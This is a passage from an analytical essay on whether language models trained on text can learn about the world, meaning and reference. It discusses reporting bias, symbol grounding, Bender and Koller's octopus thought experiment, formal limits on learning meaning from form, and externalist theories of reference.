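Only 18 of the 68 colour mentions, about 26%, are "yellow". A model that fills the gap in "a ___ banana" with "yellow" 26% of the times it names a colour is predicting the text perfectly, and the training objective rewards it for reproducing the bias in that context.

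Despite this bias, anyone who knows how often writers mention each colour can recover the true proportion by dividing 18 by 0.02 to get 900 and 50 by 0.5 to get 100. But the counts alone fit equally well with a world in which 26% of bananas are yellow and writers mention every colour at the same rate. To tell the two worlds apart, a learner needs evidence about how people talk.

People do seem to make this kind of correction. Bergey, in a University of Chicago dissertation, introduced adults to invented objects called tomas. Those who heard someone mention a "purple toma" inferred that tomas are less often purple. Bergey also measured the bias in recordings of 64 families at home and in conversations between adults. Paid raters judged how typical each adjective was of its noun. Parents, children and other adults all mostly used adjectives for atypical features. A later preprint of this work,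 *Language selectively encodes atypical features of the world* (2025), adds that parents of very young children mention typical features slightly more often than parents of older ones.

Early language models mostly reproduced the bias. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, collected people's judgments of the colours of 521 common objects. The models' colour predictions matched the skewed frequencies in text better than they matched these judgments. Training on images as well as text reduced the bias.

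Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test on much larger models. For objects with one typical colour, choosing the colour that most often preceded the object's name in Google Books was right 43.9% of the time, and the small models did no better. The largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM, given five solved examples, scored 82.3% and 80.8%. As the models grew, their answers agreed more with people's and stopped getting closer to the book counts. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may learn how people use words such as "most", which appeared in the test question, but they could not rule out that the models had memorized longer passages stating the colours.

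Kamath and colleagues found that scale did not help in the same way with picture captions. They searched LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, for words about position, number, negation and time, and checked samples by hand. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions actually describe a spatial relation such as "left of", while the word "black" occurs in 3.2%. They then tested OpenCLIP, a family of models trained on LAION to match pictures with captions. Given four options, the models scored 26–31% on spatial relations, barely better than guessing. On negation they scored about 12%, well below chance, because they tended to ignore the word "not". Neither more data nor larger networks brought them close to human performance.

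These results are compatible with the colour study. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, but "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so a model needs many more examples to learn "before". The OpenCLIP networks also have at most about a billion parameters, compared with 540 billion for the largest PaLM. Several commercial models from 2024 scored above 90% on spatial relations, though the best result on negation was 64.7%. Their developers had not published the training data, so it is unclear whether scale or deliberately collected examples led to the higher scores.

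Asking people for the missing information works well. When Kamath and colleagues gave annotators the instructions from an older captioning project, 2 captions in 100 contained a negation and 2 described a relation in time. With instructions that asked for both, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Making captions longer mostly added more of what people already tended to mention.

### What "bananas are yellow" adds

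Some ordinary sentences also correct the bias. "Bananas are yellow" is a generic statement, which generalizes about a kind without giving a number or proportion, so the odd green banana doesn't contradict it. *A Grounded Approach to Modeling Generic Knowledge Acquisition* (2021) describes a simulated learner that first saw objects in many arbitrary colours and associated each object with all of them. After it received sentences such as "watermelons are green", only the association with the stated colour grew stronger.

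However, generics don't reliably indicate proportions. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that "squares have four sides" has no exceptions, "ducks lay eggs" is true only of a subclass of ducks, and people accept "pit bulls attack children" although very few pit bulls do. A learner that took every generic to mean "most" would make new mistakes, such as concluding that most pit bulls attack children.

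Some generics also express more than frequency. Aeroplanes have wings because they are aeroplanes, but that isn't why they have passengers. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested whether models learn this difference, using 208 generic statements that people had rated for truth on a scale from −3 to 3. Adding "because they are airplanes" lowered people's average rating of "airplanes have wings" only from 2.9 to 2.6, but lowered the rating for passengers from 1.8 to 0.6.

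All the models tracked how common a property was. Once the researchers controlled for that, the difference largely disappeared in six older models and was barely detectable in GPT-3.5, but it remained clear in GPT-4. Hu and colleagues take this as proof that language alone can teach the distinction. That conclusion is a little too strong, because they do not know what GPT-4 was trained on or why it succeeded, and its developers had also trained it to answer questions. They also questioned the two newer models directly but measured the older ones by the similarity between internal representations of words.

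### Which pictures exist, and which senses they miss

Pictures have less of this bias. A photograph of a cat beside a dog shows which animal is on the left even if the caption is just "a cat and a dog". A model that predicts the pixels receives that information, although it doesn't learn from this example which words describe the animals' positions.

People still choose which pictures to take and share. Someone who films a dog riding a skateboard is likely to post the clip, but few people post clips of a sleeping dog. As with bananas, a model that assumed events happen as often as they appear in clips would greatly overestimate how often dogs skateboard. People also choose the angle, put the main subject in the middle and stop filming when nothing more seems likely to happen. Fixed cameras avoid many of these choices.

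A model that had every picture ever taken would still lack direct records of touch, smell, effort and temperature. Ordinary video files don't store readings from thermometers or force gauges. Images do give some indirect evidence, such as steam from a hot kettle or a back bent under a heavy load. Words make up for some of the missing senses better than others. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, report a comparison of 20 languages in which smell was usually the hardest sense to put into words. English speakers tend to name the source of a smell, while speakers of Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers in Malaysia, have about a dozen abstract words for odours and name odours as consistently as colours.

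People often compare data rates to argue that language captures very little of what the senses deliver. The following estimates come from Xie and Alanwar's review.

| Channel | Bits per second | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Vision, from one retina to the brain | about 10,000,000 | Guinea pig cells, scaled up to a human eye |
| Touch | about 1,000,000 | A 1980s table, with no modern figure for the whole sense |
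| Hearing | about 100,000 | The same table |
| Smell | about 100,000 | The same table |
| Speech | about 39 | Measurements in 17 languages |
| Reading | 28–45 | Reading speeds |

The sensory figures are uncertain by a factor of ten or more, partly because the result depends on whether one counts at the receptors or at the nerves leading to the brain. Another estimate puts total sensory input at about a billion bits per second. The same researchers estimate that all human behaviour amounts to only about 10 bits per second. Critics reply that this may hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement.

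The uncertainty affects a well-known estimate by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, fifty times the text in the largest training sets. Four years at eleven waking hours a day come to about 58 million seconds. At the rate in the table, two eyes would deliver about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes in that time, or seven times as much data as the text.

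Even an accurate rate would not measure knowledge. Successive moments of vision are mostly repetitive, and a few bytes of text can contain a fact that years of looking would not reveal, such as that lead melts at 327.5 °C. The rates do show that text can contain only a tiny part of the detail in what people see and feel, so anything that depends on the rest has to come from another source.

### Knowledge at second hand

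That lead example is a version of a general reply to premise 4. Most of what anyone knows about the world came from other people, so knowing a thing cannot require direct contact with it. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, develop this reply from the philosopher Alexander Bird's work. They define knowledge as justified true belief. On Bird's account, evidence is any knowledge that leads to more knowledge through successful inference, whether or not it came from the senses. Newton could therefore start from Kepler's laws without repeating Brahe's observations, and his conclusion still counts as knowledge.

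Gomes and Shyam add that nobody perceives viruses or quarks with unaided senses. Scientists read numbers and graphs on a screen, and instruments that at first aid the senses often come to replace them. Gomes and Shyam see no difference in principle between learning this way and learning about the world from text. They limit the claim to knowledge that people can put into sentences, and concede that a language model doesn't know how to ride a bicycle.

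Testimony passes on knowledge only if the speaker knows the fact and the hearer can reliably tell good sources from bad ones. Gomes and Shyam think it is enough that people supplied a reliable causal link between the facts and the model through training data and post-training. For a base model, the link's reliability is doubtful on many topics, because the loss doesn't measure truth. Gomes and Shyam also suggest that a model believes whatever it answers consistently when asked repeatedly. But a base model might continue an astronomy textbook and an astrology column with incompatible statements, and it's not obvious which of them it believes.

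A historian of the Black Death has never met anyone who lived through it, but knows a good deal about it from chronicles, tax rolls and graves. *How important is language for human like intelligence* (Lupyan et al., 2026) argues that people in general know far more than they have experienced, largely through language. So knowing about something does not require contact with it. But the historian has been ill and has seen frightened people, and uses this experience to interpret the chronicles.

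Someone who has never left one room but has a good library can know that the sea is salty, that it has tides and that ships sink in it. But this person has felt water and tasted salt in the room, so the case shows that very little direct experience may be enough, not that none is needed. A defender of premise 4 can therefore drop the claim that knowing a thing requires contact with it, and argue instead that a knower must have had contact with something. The defender would then have to explain what tasting salt adds to that person's knowledge of tides.

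Xie and Alanwar report that people born blind, who learn what animals look like largely through language, mostly agree with sighted people about animals' shape, texture and size but differ more about colour. People can also learn about shape, texture and size by touch, but not colour. Yet blind and sighted adults share the same understanding of why objects have the colours they do. Sight seems to matter for knowing particular colours and much less for explaining them. Blind people have years of experience through their other senses, so the comparison cannot settle what a learner with no senses could know.

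### Whether the people who made the records set a ceiling

Even if the ceiling that Pezzulo and colleagues suspected exists, a model can do better than the best person it learned from, as a chess experiment shows. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the text of games from the website Lichess. Each network saw only games by players rated up to a certain level, and never the board or the rules. The networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500 in 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The one trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players.

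The result depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a program favours the most probable tokens when it draws from a model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1 the program uses the probabilities as they are, and close to 0 it almost always takes the most probable token. Zhang and colleagues proved that if each teacher is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat the best of its teachers, because its expected result is the average of theirs.

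Low temperature turns this average into a majority vote. Suppose that in some position each player finds the one good move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six bad moves, each 10% of the time. A network that copies these frequencies finds the good move 40% of the time, but one that always takes the most common move finds it every time. This works only if the players' mistakes differ. If half the players fell for the same trap, a network that always took the most common move would always fall for it too. In the data, weaker players' moves were more varied, which may be why the third network gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

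A model can also surpass its sources in other ways. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), simulated experts each knew only some of the facts about a fictional world and wrote about it. When 100 experts were right about just 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a model trained on their texts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. When the experts shared misconceptions, a model could still do well if they wrote mostly about what they knew.

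The hardest questions required combining two facts when no single expert knew both. A model answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme does not cover the discovery of new skills. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to pursue this.

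None of these results violates the data-processing inequality, because the information was already spread across the records. A model that learns only from records is limited to what they jointly contain, which can be more than all their makers together knew. For example, Lowell Observatory photographed Pluto in 1915, but nobody noticed it on the plates until after its discovery in 1930.

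## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

A base model trained only on text has to work out what words are about from the words themselves, whereas the astronomers who found Pluto on old photographic plates already knew what a dot on a plate stood for. A line of argument that goes back to 1990 holds that no learner could work out meaning from text alone.

### The dictionary and the octopus

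Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the symbols in a computer program could mean something to the program itself and not just to the people who read its output. He had in mind programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes.

Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, in which every unfamiliar string is defined only by more unfamiliar strings. He considered this difficult but possible for someone learning Chinese as a second language, since scholars have deciphered ancient languages in much the same position by drawing on a first language and knowledge of the world. He thought it impossible for someone learning a first language, who has neither.

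Harnad proposed connecting some words directly to the senses. A system would keep internal copies of what its senses receive, so it could tell two horses apart. It would also learn which features separate horses from everything else, so it could name a horse. It could then learn other words from descriptions, just as someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from "a horse with stripes". Harnad therefore required only that definitions end somewhere outside language, not that the learner have contact with everything a word stands for. This is close to the weaker version of premise 4 that survives the example of the person with a library.

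Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that Harnad aimed his argument only at rule-based AI. Harnad suggested neural networks as the part of a system that could learn to recognize horses. His argument needs an extra step before it applies to language models, and Bender and Koller tried to supply that step with a thought experiment.

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

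The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked for B. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote in reply to similar messages. A may accept this, but only because A reads a meaning into it. Later, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. Bender and Koller hold that the octopus would fail because a useful answer requires matching words to real things.

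### How much depends on the definition

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a speaker could use the expression to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window, so it lies outside language. They also recognize conventional meaning, which stays the same across all uses of an expression, but they say it must also connect to something outside language.

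On this definition, text contains only the first half of each pair, and much of the conclusion follows from that. But a learner can sometimes infer the missing half from the half it has. In the diary example, muddy boots were evidence of rain that the diary never mentioned, and a letter about a broken catapult is likewise evidence of what its writer wanted. Bender and Koller describe the islanders' messages as a projection of their intents. They call it "hopeless" to reconstruct the intents from the messages alone, but this doesn't follow from the definition, and the thought experiment mostly assumes it.

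They also cite research in which Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and infants learning English picked up Mandarin speech sounds from a live speaker but not from television or radio. These findings suggest that children need interaction with other people. They are weaker evidence that text lacks what a learner needs, because television has pictures as well as words and still wasn't enough. They also provide little evidence about a learner that works quite differently from a child.

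Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, separates two requirements that arguments of this kind tend to combine. The speaker must intend to communicate, and words must connect to something beyond language, such as perception or hunger. The first requirement is doubtful, because someone may invent a notation to solve a problem with no plan to show it to anyone, and the symbols still mean something. Pavlick argues that many linguists and cognitive scientists locate meaning mostly in this kind of internal calculation, and that on that view a model's lack of communicative intent would not settle whether its words have meaning.

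### A formal version of the argument

In Bender and Koller's second example, a model learns from Java source code without seeing what the programs do. They argued that it could not learn to run the programs. Colleagues objected that public code includes unit tests, short checks in which a programmer states what a piece of code should return. Bender and Koller replied that a model could use the tests only if its developers had equipped it to interpret them.

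Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much such statements could teach an ideal learner. They call them assertions, and ordinary language contains them too, as in "This cat is the cat that Mary owns". Their learner may ask whether two expressions, e and e′, have the same value in a context κ, which is the text on either side. The answer is:

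ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

Here ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of e in that context. The learner never sees the values themselves. After a finite number of questions, it must produce a representation μ(e) of each expression. A second program, δ, then receives two representations and a context, and has to decide whether the values match without asking anything further. The learner emulates the meaning of a class of languages if, for every language in the class and every context in which both expressions are valid:

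⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) = 1

In a toy language of whole numbers and sums, such as "2+2", an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. Merrill and colleagues call this property strong transparency. The learner can go through all strings in a fixed order (0, 1, 2 and so on, then longer strings) and test whether each has the same value as "2+2". The first match is "4", the fifth string, so the learner represents "2+2" by the number 5. It also represents "1+3" by 5, but "3+3" by 7. To compare two expressions, δ only has to check whether their numbers are equal.

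Merrill and colleagues proved that this method works for every strongly transparent language. The search always ends, because in the worst case it reaches the expression itself. But the learner only learns which expressions have the same value. Nothing in the procedure connects the fifth string to four coconuts, so even perfect emulation does not amount to meaning as Bender and Koller define it.

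Each language in the class also has its own secret quantity M, which is either a whole number or infinity. The context supplies a number n, which determines whether the expression "n is less than M" is true or false. For any n, the learner may ask whether this expression has the same value as "true".

Suppose the learner queries 5, 100 and 1,000, and the answer is yes each time. M could be infinite or 1,001. The learner receives the same answers in both cases, so it produces the same representations, and δ must return the same result for n = 2,000 in both languages, although the expression is true in one and false in the other. More queries only move the problem to larger numbers. Emulation is therefore uncomputable, meaning that no program can emulate the whole class.

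The difficulty in this result comes more from requiring perfect answers in unlimited contexts than from the lack of grounding. A learner that could run the programs and watch the results would also see only finitely many comparisons, so it could not tell an infinite M from a very large one either. Merrill and colleagues point out that if n has a maximum, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. They also acknowledge that their definition allows no errors, and they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect those to be harder.

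Their appendix describes a problem closer to real training data, which comes from many people with conflicting beliefs. Suppose the learner can find out only whether at least one author would give two sentences the same truth value. If one author considers both sentences false, the answer is yes, even if another considers one of them true. The learner could ask unlimited questions of this kind and still be unable to work out which sentences match. A language model gets richer evidence, since its training data shows how often people write something and in what context.

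*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested trained networks instead of an ideal learner. Networks similar to GPT-2 and RoBERTa, trained only on expressions from a strongly transparent logical language, learned to compare and evaluate those expressions consistently. When the researchers removed only the transparency, the networks had difficulty. Context-dependence was therefore a practical obstacle for networks of that period as well as a theoretical one.

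### Meaning without reference

Researchers have long disagreed about whether meaning can be learned from text alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half of whom agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

One way to defend that view is to deny that meaning depends on reference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, observe that people understand "justice", "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion" though there is nothing to point to. They make a similar case about "postage stamp", since stamps could be made of clear glass or exist only online, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Roughly, something is a stamp if people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Because the concept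 is tied to payment, letters and delivery, people knew at once when credit cards arrived that a card could pay for stamps.

Conceptual-role semantics is the theory that a word's meaning comes from the role its concept plays in thought, mainly its relations to other concepts. If the theory is right, showing that a model lacks meaning would require examining how its internal states relate to one another, because its training data and objective would not be enough to show it.

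Piantadosi and Hill also explain why text could teach these relations. Human concepts produced the text, so a learner may be able to infer those concepts from it, as astronomers worked out a theory of gravity from the movements that gravity causes. Piantadosi and Hill compare text to repeated measurements of one quantity in a complicated physical system, which researchers showed in 1980 can sometimes reveal the shape of the whole system's behaviour. The comparison makes the idea plausible, but it doesn't show that text is rich enough for a learner to recover these relations.

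They don't claim that models have everything people have. They accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, including what one looks like, and that reference matters for some words. In their view, meaning comes in degrees. The word "water" meant something before anyone knew that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen, and that discovery added to its meaning.

These examples weaken Harnad's argument less than they seem to. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" because they know what aphids and accordions are, and they learned those words, or other words used to explain them, partly through their senses. A few words need no referent, but this doesn't show that a whole vocabulary could do without referents.

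Another difficulty is that much of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence concerns only how closely distances between words inside a model match people's judgments of how similar those words are. Conceptual-role semantics traditionally also requires sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes. A model could place "stamp" near "letter" and still fail to infer that an unstamped letter may not arrive. Models have become much better at such inferences since 2022, so this difficulty is now less serious.

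*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects the theory's application to language models even in its most favourable case, the word "and". Many proponents think that simple rules fix what "and" means: from A and B, one may infer "A and B", and from "A and B", either part. The paper maintains that the word is still meaningless when a model outputs it. The disagreement depends partly on whether A and B must already be meaningful sentences. If so, the rules cannot give meaning to a system that starts with none. If any well-formed strings will do, a system can follow the rules by shape alone, and Harnad's original question arises again.

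Xie and Alanwar take a position in between, comparing words to entries in a shared codebook. Text lists the entries and shows how they relate, but the content of each entry comes from the senses. A model trained on text can therefore recover the codebook's structure but has to infer the content from neighbouring entries. This reasonably describes what text supplies directly, but it leaves open how much a learner can infer.

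### From relations between words to the world

According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, Søgaard argues that even reference can probably be learned from raw text, because the higher-order patterns in which words occur together are stable across languages and media. If words relate to one another in the same way as the things they stand for, a learner may be able to match the two structures.

Compass directions show what this would involve. Pavlick notes that someone lost in the woods who learns which way is north and which is east can work out south and west. A person who knows only how the four words relate has eight ways to match them to directions on the ground, because a square fits onto itself in eight ways. They can narrow these down by reading that the sun rises in the east and, in Europe, stands in the south at noon. But they then have to identify the sun, presumably through its relations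 to other things. Søgaard in effect claims that the whole web of words fits the world well in only one way.

There is some support for this. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which researchers aligned the words of two languages without a dictionary, using only the patterns within each language. This roughly solves the second-language version of Harnad's problem without the codebreaker's knowledge of the world. Matching words to things is harder, because a model's representation of the world has to share enough structure with its representation of language. Pavlick reports that the largest language models of the time, given a few examples, could match words for directions and colours to what they refer to significantly above chance, but far from perfectly. Because the models were given examples, these tests don't show that the match is possible without any.

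Søgaard's claim bears directly on another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, in which a model is trained on English text and a separate set of photographs, with nothing to show which words go with which pictures. Bender and Koller considered it absurd to ask this model how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. If a learner could align the structure of the text with that of the photographs without help, the question would be fair. A model trained only on text might have all the structure needed on the text side, but it would have no photographs to match the text to. Some philosophers hold that it could still refer to things in the world, through its connection to the people who wrote the text.

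Pavlick's main conclusion is that nobody yet knew enough about models' internal workings to say whether lack of grounding disqualifies them. If someone could map a text-trained model's concepts onto those of a grounded system and preserve all the relations between them, any calculation in one could in principle take place in the other, and the difference in training would matter little. A model's poor answers about the physical world can't settle this, because researchers usually compare the model with people, who differ from it in many other ways. A fair test would compare two models trained on the same language, one with grounding and one without. Pavlick's group tried this with cooking videos and found no measurable difference, but Pavlick declined to count the result as evidence, partly because the group might have combined words and video badly.

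This is a good reason to examine representations, and the Othello and taxi studies show that researchers can do so in small networks. But examining them doesn't make the dispute entirely empirical, because someone who thinks meaning requires a causal connection to the world could accept a perfect map between the two sets of concepts and still say that only one set has meaning.

### What happened to the octopus

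Bender and Koller tried their bear problem on a real model. They gave GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the start of a story in which a man with only some sticks asks a survivalist how to escape a bear. One of its five continuations advised him to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another to strap the sticks to his chest. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and it gave only wrong answers, including seven, six and ten. They argued that this sum was beyond "any pure LM".

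That prediction was wrong. GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI introduced in 2020 and trained only on text, could reliably add two-digit numbers after seeing a few solved examples. Current models give sensible advice about bears and detailed instructions for building a catapult, including what to change if the arm keeps snapping. Developers train these models beyond text prediction and often include images, but the models can do this in large part because people have written about these subjects. The octopus had heard only two people's small talk, whereas the text people have written includes safety leaflets, engineering manuals, conversations with people who survived bear attacks and long arguments about why somebody's catapult failed.

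Bender and Koller anticipated the point about quantity and answered that people constantly think of new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. But a network trained to predict doesn't have to memorize. The Othello network trained without a quarter of all possible games still made legal moves in those games.

The bear example is also a poor test of whether someone understands English. A fluent speaker who has never met a bear or built anything might give terrible advice, and Bender and Koller acknowledge that the task requires reasoning and creativity too.

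These failures don't refute their claim about meaning, because good advice about bears does not prove that a model has recovered anyone's intent. They said that if models trained without translated examples came to translate as accurately as models trained with them, this could show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, rather than that their conclusion was wrong. A defender could likewise argue that answering well about the catapult doesn't require understanding.

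The octopus example was meant to show that a system that lacks meaning will eventually fail in conversation. Defending the claim this way gives up that prediction, because it allows a system to lack meaning and still give useful answers to new questions. Lacking meaning would still matter in some other tasks. Bender and Koller noted that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects, and a model that accepts only text cannot even attempt this.

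### Harnad on performance without grounding

Harnad accepts that ChatGPT performs far better than he would have expected, but he denies that it understands. In *Language Writ Large*, a 2025 journal article written largely as a dialogue with GPT-4, he suggests that language itself contains constraints that become useful to a model only at enormous scale, though he calls this a hunch.

The first is that the model benefits from other people's grounding. The people who wrote its training text had connected their words to things through their senses, and the text reflects those connections. He also points to the circularity of definitions, in which words explain one another, and to the way producing and understanding language mirror each other. He suggests that sentences, in huge numbers, may come to resemble what they describe, and that neural networks may develop something like categorical perception,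 the human tendency to exaggerate similarities within a category and differences between categories. His last and most tentative suggestion draws on a conjecture by the linguist Noam Chomsky about the laws of thought.

Several of these hunches are close to Piantadosi and Hill's explanation of why text is informative. If a large body of text resembles the world, a learner can learn a good deal about the world from it, whatever we call the result. Harnad, however, holds that a model can exploit this resemblance without its words being connected to anything. So far the hunches explain success after the fact, and they would be more convincing if they predicted which tasks a text-trained model should still fail.

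Harnad thinks the proper test of understanding is whether a robot could match people in everything they do with words and things. He doesn't think passing it would fully settle whether the robot understands, because understanding a sentence also feels like something. He cites the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a program's instructions by hand and produces perfect Chinese replies without understanding them. Searle could carry out a chatbot's program this way, but he could not become a robot by following its program, because seeing and moving involve more than computation. Harnad therefore objects to saying that ChatGPT understands, both because it has no sensorimotor grounding and because it does not feel, and giving it cameras and arms would answer only the first objection.

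## Whether a language model's words refer to things

Harnad holds that a system's words can stand for things only if some of them connect to things through the system's own senses. Many philosophers of language reject this for names and for words such as "water". They think people can refer to something they have never encountered by using a word they learned from someone else. A language model gets all its words from people, so its words might refer in the same way.

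### Words, speakers and knowledge

Suppose a chatbot outputs "Peano taught in Bologna". The Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano taught in Turin, not Bologna. One can ask whether the word "Peano" in this output refers to him, whether the model itself refers to him, and whether the model knows who he was.

A language model's words may refer to things even if the model itself doesn't. The words in a photocopied biography refer to its subject, but the copier isn't talking about anybody and knows nothing about the subject's life. A person's words can also refer to something other than what the person is talking about. Someone who mistakes a stranger for Jones and says "Jones is raking the leaves" uses a name that refers to Jones, but is talking about the stranger.

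In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy point out that whether a model's words refer to things has practical consequences. If "Peano" in the chatbot's output refers to nobody, the sentence about Bologna is false only under some reader's interpretation, and checking a model's output for truth becomes a dispute over how to interpret it.

### How words get their referents

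In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued for externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the word's history. They argued against a theory long popular in philosophy, that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs about its bearer.

In Kripke's account, somebody first gives a thing its name, in what he called a baptism, and other people learn the name from those who were there and pass it on. A speaker today who says "Peano" is connected to Peano by a chain of books and teachers, and this link can make the name refer to him even if the speaker is badly wrong about what Peano did.

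Putnam's best-known argument uses an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and kettles is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. Nobody could tell the two liquids apart in everyday life. The inhabitants speak what sounds like English and call their liquid "water". In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew what the liquids were made of, a person on Earth and a double on Twin Earth could have had the same beliefs about "water". Putnam concluded that their words still referred to different liquids, because each community had always used the word for the liquid around it.

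Experts can also help fix what a word refers to. Many English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech and believe the same things about both. But if such a speaker points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false. The speaker's word refers to beeches because the community has used it for beeches and ordinary speakers defer to people who can tell the trees apart.

### One false sentence about Peano

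Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply externalism to language models. They adapt another of Putnam's examples, in which ants crawling through the sand at a picnic happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. He has said something false, since Kurt Gödel proved it, while the ants' tracks mean nothing, even though they look like a sentence.

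Luke had never heard of Peano before reading a one-sentence article that contained the same mistake. His only substantive belief about Peano is therefore false, though it is true of Gödel. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's message would be a true statement about Gödel. But it is a false statement about Peano, so Luke's word "Peano" must refer to Peano.

1. Luke's word refers to Peano although Luke has never had contact with him and could not tell him from Gödel.
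2. What connects the word to Peano is its history, which runs through the article back to Peano.
3. The text that developers use to train a model has a history of the same kind.
4. A model's lack of contact with Peano therefore does not prevent its word "Peano" from referring to him.

Mandelkern and Linzen respond to the argument that a model's words don't refer to things because the model receives only strings of symbols, and the shapes of symbols cannot determine what they refer to. They agree that shapes cannot determine reference, but argue that the strings in the training data have histories, and that a word's history can fix what it refers to even if the user doesn't know that history. For example, Luke's word refers to Peano even though Luke is wrong about where the word comes from.

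They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. On their account, that depends on whether a model belongs to a speech community in the way Luke does, and their only evidence that it does is that models converse in fairly ordinary ways. Their argument is also compatible with much of what Bender and Koller say. Even if the octopus never works out what "coconut" stands for, the word could still refer to coconuts when the octopus sends it.

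One might object that using a word requires drawing the right inferences from it, such as that an elm is a tree. Mandelkern and Linzen think models should be able to learn these inferences, since they are connections between words. Ambiguity looks harder, because in "Kim won't eat the kiwi" a human speaker's intention seems to settle whether "kiwi" means the fruit or the bird. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* makes such cases central, arguing that nearly any expression has several possible interpretations and only a speaker's intentions can select one. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a network's internal representations of an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses. If the model is using "kiwi" for the bird, it should also give the names of other birds a higher probability in that position. This answers the worry only if the clusters already stand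 for fruits and birds, which the argument from history has to show.

Their paper closes with Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and writes things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would probably accept that Izzy has joined the speech community and is referring to Peano. The case is good evidence against a sensory requirement for reference, but weaker evidence about models, because Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and readers may credit him with reference because they assume he means what he writes.

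### Oxygen, and the intention to refer

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), replies that a word's history cannot by itself explain what the word refers to. A good explanation of why "water" refers to H₂O has to cite something true of H₂O and not of the alternatives. History rules out XYZ, because there is none on Earth. But every sample of water that people have talked about also contained oxygen. The word's history therefore connects it to oxygen as much as to H₂O, and doesn't explain why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen.

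Ostertag considers whether deference to experts could fill the gap, so that "water" would refer to H₂O because chemists apply the word to pure samples of H₂O and never to pure oxygen. But a thirsty chemist will also ask for a glass of water that is far from pure, and even at work, a chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept a mixture of isotopes that would ruin a sensitive experiment. Something has to determine which of these uses the rest of the community defers to, and it is hard to see what could do so except the beliefs and abilities that the argument from history was supposed to make unnecessary.

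The oxygen problem is serious for any theory that relies on history alone, but less serious for the claim about models. Whatever makes the human word "water" refer to H₂O rather than oxygen, a model that can inherit the reference of human words doesn't have to establish it again. Similarly, the history of Luke's word "Peano" involves both Peano and his beard, but nobody expects Luke to have settled which one the name refers to.

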